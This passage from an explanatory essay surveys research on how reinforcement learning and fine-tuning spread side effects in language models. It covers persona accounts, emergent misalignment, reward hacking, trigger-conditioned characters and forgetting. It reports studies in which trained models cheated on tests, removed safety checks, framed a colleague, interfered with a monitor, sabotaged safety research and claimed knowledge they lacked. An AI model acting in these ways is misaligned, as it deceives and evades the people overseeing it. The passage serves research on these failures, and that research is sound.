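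Juzek and Ward tested the link more directly by asking people to choose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 choices after removing careless ones. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

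This preference may not be real. The main test was significant (p < 0.01), but it treated every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs. The paper reports that result as highly significant too, but the reported statistic compares 52.4% with zero rather than 50%. Calculated from the same figures, the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, choosing them only 46.6% of the time.

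Even a preference this small could matter if it is real. The difference between two reward model scores is usually interpreted as the log-odds that people will prefer one response to the other. A preference of 52.4% then gives a difference of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. At that $\delta$, a feature would take about 990 steps to go from 1% to 10% in the worked example, roughly twice as long as before. But the difference here comes from a whole set of words, so the frequency of any single word would probably grow more slowly.

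### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Reward models can also have preferences that no rater intended. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

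The reward models often disagreed, even when they came from the same developer. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own) near the top. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and also favored "opportunity" and "discovery". A company that switched from one reward model to the other could therefore encourage different habits without meaning to.

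The reward models also tended to give higher scores to common words, though a word's frequency should have no bearing on whether it is a good answer. Eight of the ten models did this for the "greatest thing" question, and five did after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is. For the "worst thing ever", seven did before that adjustment and eight after it. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the text-predicting models on which developers build reward models.

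Some words for groups of people received very low scores. One reward model ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom of its vocabulary, among fragments of code. The researchers think such words scored low because they often appear in the unsafe or rejected responses that developers use to train reward models. If so, the words lost value because of the responses they appeared in, much as an incidental cue might lose value for an animal. But this change happened inside the reward model, as it learned to predict people's preferences. A language model trained on its scores might learn to avoid the words without assigning them any value of its own.

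Scores for one-word answers are also a limited guide to what training will do. Negative words scored higher when the question was about the worst thing ever, so a word's score depends on the prompt. Adding the same word to a long answer could affect the score differently. Christian and colleagues did not use the ten reward models to train a language model, so the scores show which words training might favor but not how common those words would become.

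## The view that reward changes the character the model plays

Similar wording or style can explain how a verbal habit spreads, but some side effects of training look nothing like the behavior that caused them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The team first reported this result in 2025 and analyzes it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many other settings.

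The same sort of person might write insecure code and wish to enslave people, even though the two have few words in common. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base their explanation on this in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to imitate them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to.

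On this account, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into code is less likely to be a competent, ethical programmer and more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant behave more like a malicious person in other situations too. The same reasoning applies to harmless quirks. Models trained to use archaic bird names have also said that the United States has 38 states, as if they were writing in the 19th century.

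### A character as something reward can strengthen

A character spreads by the same rule as an incidental word. Suppose a model plays a malicious character in a share $w$ of its responses and its usual assistant in the rest. If the malicious character scores higher on the training task, $w$ grows as the word's frequency did, slowly at first and then faster.

Now take some other behavior on an unrelated prompt, which the malicious character shows with probability $q_m$ and the assistant with probability $q_a$. If training changes $w$ by $\Delta w$, the rate of that behavior changes by

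$$\Delta w\,(q_m - q_a).$$

For example, if $q_m$ is 0.4, $q_a$ is zero and $w$ rises from 1% to 50%, the behavior goes from 0.4% of responses to 20%, although nobody scored it. The persona account is therefore compatible with the view that reward strengthens whatever accompanies it. The persona account adds that behaviors change together when they belong to the same character in the text the model learned from.

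A real model doesn't switch neatly between two characters. Marks and colleagues also consider a stricter version of the account, in which fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating about who is writing, but they judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Rewarding wrong answers and selfish choices

Betley and colleagues trained models on examples, while Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether reward has a similar effect. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, on coding, health, legal or car maintenance questions. A grader rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. The researchers then gave the models 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behavior, such as a question about what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned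 only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training continued. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues compared versions from before incoherence reached 5%. A score carries much less information than a written example, but they suggest that reward could still make a model misaligned because the model already represents something like a bad character.

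The models' written reasoning supports this view. After the models were trained on inaccurate answers, their reasoning more often mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT".

The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o showed no such difference. This may be because reinforcement learning is slow to strengthen a character the model rarely plays, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on that character's responses.

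Wang and colleagues also looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, the one they call the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable people. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But these models had learned from examples, so the result doesn't show that reward strengthened the same feature in o3-mini.

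The toxic persona feature also doesn't account for all the misalignment in the study. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned responses without much activity in the feature. Those models were often incoherent, and harmless training data had nearly as much effect as flawed data.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded selfish choices instead of wrong answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers rewarded a model for its own payoff over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect.

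The model then behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money, and on a test of how much weight it gave to another person's payoff. It also scored as more selfish on a narcissism questionnaire. A model that had simply learned to pick the larger payoff for itself would also behave more selfishly on the first two tests. The questionnaire doesn't offer payoffs, so it is better evidence of a change in character, although it measures only how the model describes itself.

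If reward selects a character, good behavior should also generalize beyond the situations where it was rewarded. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including some in domains outside the training.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Developers rarely reward wrong answers on purpose, but they can by accident. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this in the company's coding environments also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

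Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. They gave the models six tests of misalignment. In one, the model could frame a human colleague for a violation to expand its own role. In another, it could interfere with a system meant to monitor it.

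| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages don't show how unevenly the misconduct was spread across the six tests. The colleague test accounts for about 84% of the first run's total, and two tests contributed nothing. A general shift toward a malicious character should have raised the scores more evenly. The smaller Olmo model also became somewhat more misaligned when the researchers trained it with the hacks disabled, so cheating may not have caused all of the change.

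An earlier OpenAI study also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it more often removed safety checks and claimed to know things it could find out only with tools it didn't have. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also reports that the exploits models learn are not always narrow.

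Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the way to pass was to cheat. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the increase. The persona account predicts this, because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character.

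Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favorably and kept doing so when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

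This is hard for the persona account to explain if the assistant's stated beliefs reflect its character. Jose and Stastny argue that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with misconduct and the new text did not override that association. Documents that linked cheating with ethical stances the model had not already associated with it did lead models that later cheated to adopt those stances.

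Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried the opposite of inoculation. They told models that cheating would be terrible and evil, then rewarded them for cheating. Disobeying such an instruction ought to be strong evidence of a bad character, but the models' scores on misalignment tests hardly changed. The models never mentioned the instruction, so they may have learned to ignore it. Yudelson and Ivanov also hadn't trained the models on documents about cheating, which they suggest may prime a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character.

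### How far a behavior spreads from its training prompt

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only under its Nerdy instructions, but the model mentioned them elsewhere too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes a rule for when training under one prompt should affect behavior under others. It holds that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior even when a prompt asks it to play someone else. Training should change behavior everywhere if the prompt brings out a character close to the default, and have a more local effect if the character is very different.

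To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users' mistakes and reward hacking. For each behavior, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. Before training, they averaged each original model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far each average was from the average with no added system prompt. They defined narrowness as the behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

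Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, leaving about half of the variation unexplained in Qwen and about two-thirds in Llama. All 120 models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the correlation may not hold for reinforcement learning.

The researchers also replaced some of the trained models' activations with those from before training. In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, replacing activations at the prompt's own tokens greatly reduced the mentions. In a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins across many prompts, replacing activations at the tokens that mark the start of every assistant response had a larger effect. A behavior that spreads therefore seems to depend more on what all prompts have in common.

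They then tested whether changing a prompt's distance from the default changes the spread. They first trained a model under a prompt called "Playful Mentor" to respond to web texts as it would without the prompt. When they later taught it reward hacking under that prompt, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. In another comparison, narrowness for sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points even though the first stage hardly changed the distance, so distance is evidently not the only thing that affects the spread.

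In this experiment, models mentioned goblins mostly under the playful prompt, but ChatGPT also mentioned them without it. Earlier training may explain the difference. When models had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, narrowness after later goblin training under other prompts fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. OpenAI had found many goblin examples in its own fine-tuning data.

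One experiment in the same paper did use reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems under a prompt that described it as a programmer. It then cheated on about 50% of problems under that prompt and about 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

These results can be explained without assuming that the model plays a character. Two prompts that produce similar activations will probably also produce similar gradients, so the formula for how training on one response affects another makes much the same prediction as the character view. Calling the average activation a persona vector doesn't show that it represents a personality rather than some other effect of the prompt.

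### Behaviors that earlier documents link

A stronger test is to invent a character and see whether training a model on one of its behaviors also brings out the others. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated behaviors each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another loves owls and acacia trees. The researchers trained a model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on examples of just one of a character's behaviors.

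The other behavior then appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to relevant questions, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model that had learned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse. The other behavior never appeared after training on the documents alone or the examples alone.

The second behavior rarely appeared when Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a substitute for the first. Across six substitutions, it appeared in at most 10% of responses, and the model trained to prefer cats instead of owls never expressed a preference for acacias. Links between behaviors could also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After rubber-duck training, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time, although no document had mentioned the rubber-duck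 behavior and whisky recommendations together.

This is good evidence that associations learned from text can determine which behaviors change together. Owls and acacias have no obvious connection to success or failure, so the link between them can be explained without a general sense of good and bad. However, the training used examples rather than rewards, and some of the documents stated the link very strongly. One character description specified that anyone who prefers another animal to owls also prefers another tree to acacias, which is a tighter link between two habits than ordinary text usually contains.

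### What the account predicts for a meaningless cue

Suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers to arithmetic problems, whether or not there is a triangle in the margin. The triangle gives no information about what kind of character would answer correctly, so the reward favors the same competent character in both cases, and the triangle by itself should not affect the model's later travel advice.

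Suppose instead that every rewarded problem has a triangle and that the training changes the model's character. If the findings about system prompts carry over, the change should spread widely, because a small triangle would hardly move the model away from its default persona. The model would then give different travel advice even without the triangle, whereas conditioned value should affect its advice mainly when the triangle is present. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* varied only system prompts and leaves open whether the pattern holds for less explicit kinds of context.

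Even a meaningless cue can come to control whether a model expresses a character, if training pairs the two. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 500 harmful responses to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless responses to the same prompts without the trigger. Afterward, the models expressed the harmful character strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent.

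The trigger resembles a conditioned cue, but it reliably indicated which character to play. An incidental triangle would do that only if the rewarded responses differed in character depending on whether the triangle was present. A model could also learn to use the trigger to select a character without the trigger having any positive or negative value.

Researchers have used automated searches to find nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests even without such training. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model represents its assistant as more compliant toward people who type gibberish. They suggest that the strings interfere with how the model portrays the character, much as a drunken author might write a character badly. This is plausible, but it would mean that the persona account alone couldn't explain an effect of the triangle, because something outside the character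 would have to produce it.

### Whether a good character and things going well are the same

The persona account and the account based on a general sense of good and bad could describe the same mechanism. Models mostly play a helpful, competent character, which usually succeeds, so rewarding success might move a model toward both a good character and a state in which things are going well. Both kinds of representation also seem to exist before a model becomes an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* studies a direction that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters, and this direction is already present in models trained only to predict text, as is Han and colleagues' maze axis.

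Steering experiments suggest that a model's representation of reward and punishment is at least partly separate from the character it plays. Han and colleagues' punishment vector made models refuse more requests, but when Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, it recommended more illegal actions. Character also doesn't determine success, since a villain can be confident and successful while a conscientious assistant fails at its task.

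The character may also affect what counts as going well. Gilg and colleagues saw a shift in their preference vector when Gemma played an evil character. This would make sense if the model had one scale of value and the character determined where each task fell on it.

Measuring the angle between the two directions in one model would help but wouldn't settle the matter. Hahm and colleagues took the direction for one of a character's two behaviors, removed any overlap with the direction for the other, and steered models with what remained. The other behavior still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of responses at the most effective settings. Two representations can evidently be linked even if their directions don't overlap.

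The assistant's preferences can also affect text it isn't supposed to write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. It showed a similar bias across many variants, while the version trained only to predict text typically gave each side about a 50% chance. A preference apparently biased the model's prediction, though training to avoid harmful text could also explain this example, since "tails" would have led to the poisoning request.

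## The view that reinforcement learning itself spills over little

A skeptic can argue that reinforcement learning usually changes unrelated behavior very little, whether through a general sense of value, incidental habits or a change of character. The model trains on responses it already tends to write, so it can often earn more reward with only a small adjustment. On this view, the most striking side effects come from other kinds of training, or from rewards that favored bad behavior.

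### Staying close to the original model

The main evidence for this view comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They used GRPO for some models, rewarding only success and not penalizing drift from the original model, and supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts for others. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

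They then tested the models on six benchmarks of other abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and coding. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses, which researchers call forgetting, and these were largest after mathematics training.

To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the original on the new task:

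$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}} \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to responses the original often wrote. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classifying network, where no measure of change in the weights or activations accounted for more than 58%. In the language models, the curve accounted for only 71%.

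Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and makes bad responses less likely. To test these two differences separately, the researchers added one method that reinforces the model's own correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, and another that learns from good and bad answers taken from other sources. Only the methods that used the model's own responses kept the model close to its original state, whether or not they penalized bad responses.

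Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting with a right-or-wrong reward, policy gradient training ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. If the model can represent any policy, this one keeps the original correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" correctly and tersely 15% of the time, correctly and chattily 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct would be terse 75% of the time and chatty 25% of the time. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6. Supervised fine-tuning on chatty answers alone could produce a model that is just as accurate but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. Like the theorem, these figures swap the two models in the divergence formula, a version that predicted forgetting almost as well in the small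 network.

The theorem also suggests a limit on how much training can strengthen incidental habits. If "Certainly" opens 10% of a model's responses to a prompt but 15% of its correct ones, training for correctness should raise that share only to 15%. This limit doesn't apply when the reward itself favors the word, as OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality seems to have favored mentions of goblins.

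### Later tests of RL's Razor

Later experiments mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they cast doubt on the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used to answer science questions. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone. It also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. This doesn't test the rule directly, because the researchers measured divergence on the older tasks and began reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

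*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also found that the size of the drift did not predict forgetting. The model trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of only 0.2 percentage points on earlier tests. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning drifted about as far by the paper's measure, but kept only 83% of its earlier performance. However, reinforcement learning had raised the target score only from 44.8% to 47.2%, so there was little new learning to cause forgetting.

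Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which may have been in the models' training data, or too narrow a range of tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and medical questions.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks | Loss in points |
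|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

Reinforcement learning again forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but its loss of 11 or 14 points is not negligible. The drift penalty reduced the loss here but did not reliably improve final accuracy across model sizes. Luo and colleagues suggest the penalty was unreliable because it uses prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how behavior changes on earlier tasks.

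### Side effects that depend on the training method

A skeptic can also point out that much of the evidence for spillover comes from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with supervised fine-tuning, and the studies of Ducky and of goblins under different system prompts used the same method. Most of the maze effects also came from supervised training, and some of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may have come from training on recycled responses.

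The results can also depend on how much of the model the training changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, then $B$ has 5,000 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 5,000 columns, where $r$ is the rank. Training adjusts 10,000 numbers at rank 1 and 320,000 at rank 32, instead of the 25 million in $W$.

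Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning on the same data. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

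Full fine-tuning often made the model answer in code, which could have hidden misalignment. But when the researchers prompted a related coding model to reason in prose, at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned. They suggest that a small adapter can't learn a specialized way to write insecure code, so it uses a malicious character the model already represents, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill by itself.

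This pattern doesn't always hold. Smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning on good medical advice. Changing all the weights therefore doesn't prevent spillover from every dataset, even though a small adapter can increase it for some. The comparison involved no rewards, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would have done.

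Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested the insecure-code effect on 12 open models, using rank-32 adapters to train them on either secure or insecure code. Only two models became clearly more misaligned after insecure code in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared only after the model had mostly learned the task. At step 8 of 40 in one run, it had learned 93% of the coding behavior and showed no significant increase in misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early kept at least 90% of the learning without a significant increase in misalignment.

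A skeptic can conclude that overtraining causes much of the effect. But there may have been increases that weren't statistically significant. The two consistently affected models were also among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. If size makes models more susceptible, results from small open models may understate the risk in larger commercial ones.

### What random rewards do

Random rewards are a useful baseline because they don't depend on what the model writes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

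The model often solved problems by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Random rewards increased the share of answers that used this method from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0% of the time. If those rates had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have added

$$0.25 \times (60.9 - 28.0) \approx 8.2$$

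percentage points. Even using code every time would have added only 11.5, so the change of method accounts for about half the gain at most.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the change comes from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains. They find that clipping makes the model's responses less varied, but that this alone does not make them more accurate.

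The model may also have memorized some of the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that, on newly generated calculations, random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably help.

But memorization can't explain every gain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated arithmetic problems and saw large gains in some runs. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, from before and after the start of a more task-focused stage of pretraining, on the same responses with the same random rewards. On one set of responses, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on what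 pretraining has prepared the model to learn.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. They kept an instruction to solve the math problem in 32 runs and removed it in another 32. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems started at 20.5%. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction did not predict reward, yet it determined whether training could change the model's arithmetic. A cue can evidently affect what a model learns by bringing out a relevant ability, without acquiring any value.

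### Narrow and broad prompts

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Shao and colleagues also used, was the model that improved on narrow mathematics prompts in Clay and colleagues' random-reward experiments. After training on a broad set of user conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

The effect on OLMo 3 was more damaging. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, a supervised fine-tuned version fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less on tests of general knowledge (from about 65% to 62%) and instruction following (from 79% to 77%). When the researchers used 10,000 prompts of many kinds, all three scores collapsed.

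A skeptic can take the narrow result as evidence that even badly designed reinforcement learning mostly damages performance in the domain it trains on. The broad result is harder to dismiss, because nobody rewarded the model for losing its abilities, so the losses are spillover in the sense used here. But they don't show that damage spreads far beyond the training prompts, because the broad set already included mathematics, coding and instruction following. The narrow set was also smaller, so the model saw each narrow prompt far more often, and breadth may not be the only cause of the difference between the results.

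Neither result tests conditioned value, because the random rewards were equally likely whatever cue was present. Similarly, the Rescorla group that learned almost no fear of the tone received shocks that were equally likely with or without it.

### What a small average change can hide

A model can stay close to the original on average and still change a great deal in one respect. Suppose training raises mentions of goblins from 0.1% to 10% of responses and changes nothing else. The divergence is then

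$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.1} + 0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.9} \approx 0.10.$$

A hundredfold increase in the habit therefore adds only 0.10 to the divergence. If that increase happened on 1% of prompts, the average divergence would be 0.001, which a researcher could easily overlook.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting that shows how little reassurance a small average can give. On an earlier task, the average score can change by at most

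$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on that task. With scores from 0 to 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of just 0.0001 per token would still allow a change of 22 percentage points. The actual change could be much smaller, but the measurement alone doesn't rule out a large one.

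Training on the five tasks with GRPO lowered the model's average score on 11 other benchmarks by 6.4 points. Its score on questions about real-world photographs fell by 20.7 points, while its score on a visual mathematics test rose by 8.2.

Benchmarks can also miss side effects altogether. The six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used mostly test whether a model knows facts, follows instructions or writes working code. A model could keep its scores on all six while flattering users more or mentioning goblins in every conversation.

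### What a skeptic can still maintain

This view is well supported when a reward accurately checks success on a narrow task, because reinforcement learning tends to preserve other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on answers the model didn't write. The advantage comes mainly from training on the model's own responses, so methods without rewards may share it. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network, supervised fine-tuning on examples chosen to keep it as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

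The claim that reinforcement learning has few side effects whatever it rewards is harder to defend. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when researchers rewarded inaccurate answers, and Llama-3.3-70B became misaligned as it learned to cheat on faulty coding tests. A skeptic can blame the choice of reward in both cases, but developers may not recognize a bad reward in advance, as OpenAI's experience with its Nerdy reward shows.

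## Whether cues acquire value in language models, and how to find out

The four accounts disagree most sharply about cues that were present when a model received reward but didn't affect the reward. Suppose a model was trained on arithmetic problems with triangles in the margin, and it now answers travel questions more confidently when a triangle is on the page. The triangle may have gained value, making the model more likely to accept or pursue whatever appears with it. Or the triangle may trigger a way of answering that the model learned when triangles were present, such as stating a result without checking it.

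A single behavior rarely shows which explanation is right. A dog's salivation at a bell shows that the bell triggers salivation, but not that the dog would choose to hear the bell. The sign-tracking rats gave better evidence of value, because they poked their noses into a hole to make a lever appear. The equivalent for a language model would be a preference for options with a triangle beside them in choices unrelated to arithmetic, or a new habit that the model picks up because it makes triangles appear.

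### A bonus that GRPO ignores

GRPO rules out the simplest way for a triangle to gain value. Suppose the scoring program adds one point to every response whenever the prompt contains a triangle. Four responses of different quality might then score as follows:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without the bonus | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
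| Reward with the bonus | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Advantage without the bonus | −1.16 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Advantage with the bonus | −1.16 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0 |

The bonus raises each reward and the group's mean by the same amount, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean:

$$(r_i + c) - \operatorname{mean}(r + c) = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r).$$

It doesn't change the standard deviation either. So two training runs with the same starting weights and random draws would produce the same model, apart from rounding errors, even if the triangle earned a bonus in only one of them.

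GRPO also cancels out a bonus that multiplies the reward. If the triangle doubled every reward, the standard deviation would double too, and the advantages would stay the same. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Han and colleagues used in the maze, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so doubling the rewards would double the advantages. The model would then learn faster which responses to prompts with triangles are better, but it wouldn't learn that triangles themselves are good.

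A rat that learns to expect food after a tone has to store that expectation in its brain. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't need to store the expected reward in its weights, because GRPO recalculates it for each group of responses and then discards it.

### Four ways a cue can still matter

The cancellation fails if the cue indicates which response will be rewarded. Suppose short answers score 1 and long answers 0 when there is a triangle, and the reverse when there is a circle. The model will learn to adjust the length of its answers to the symbol. If it starts out writing short answers half the time, the average reward is initially 0.5 with either symbol, so neither predicts more reward than the other. Cues can therefore gain complete control over a response without differing in value.

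Unequal success rates are a subtler exception. When answers are simply right or wrong and the model succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

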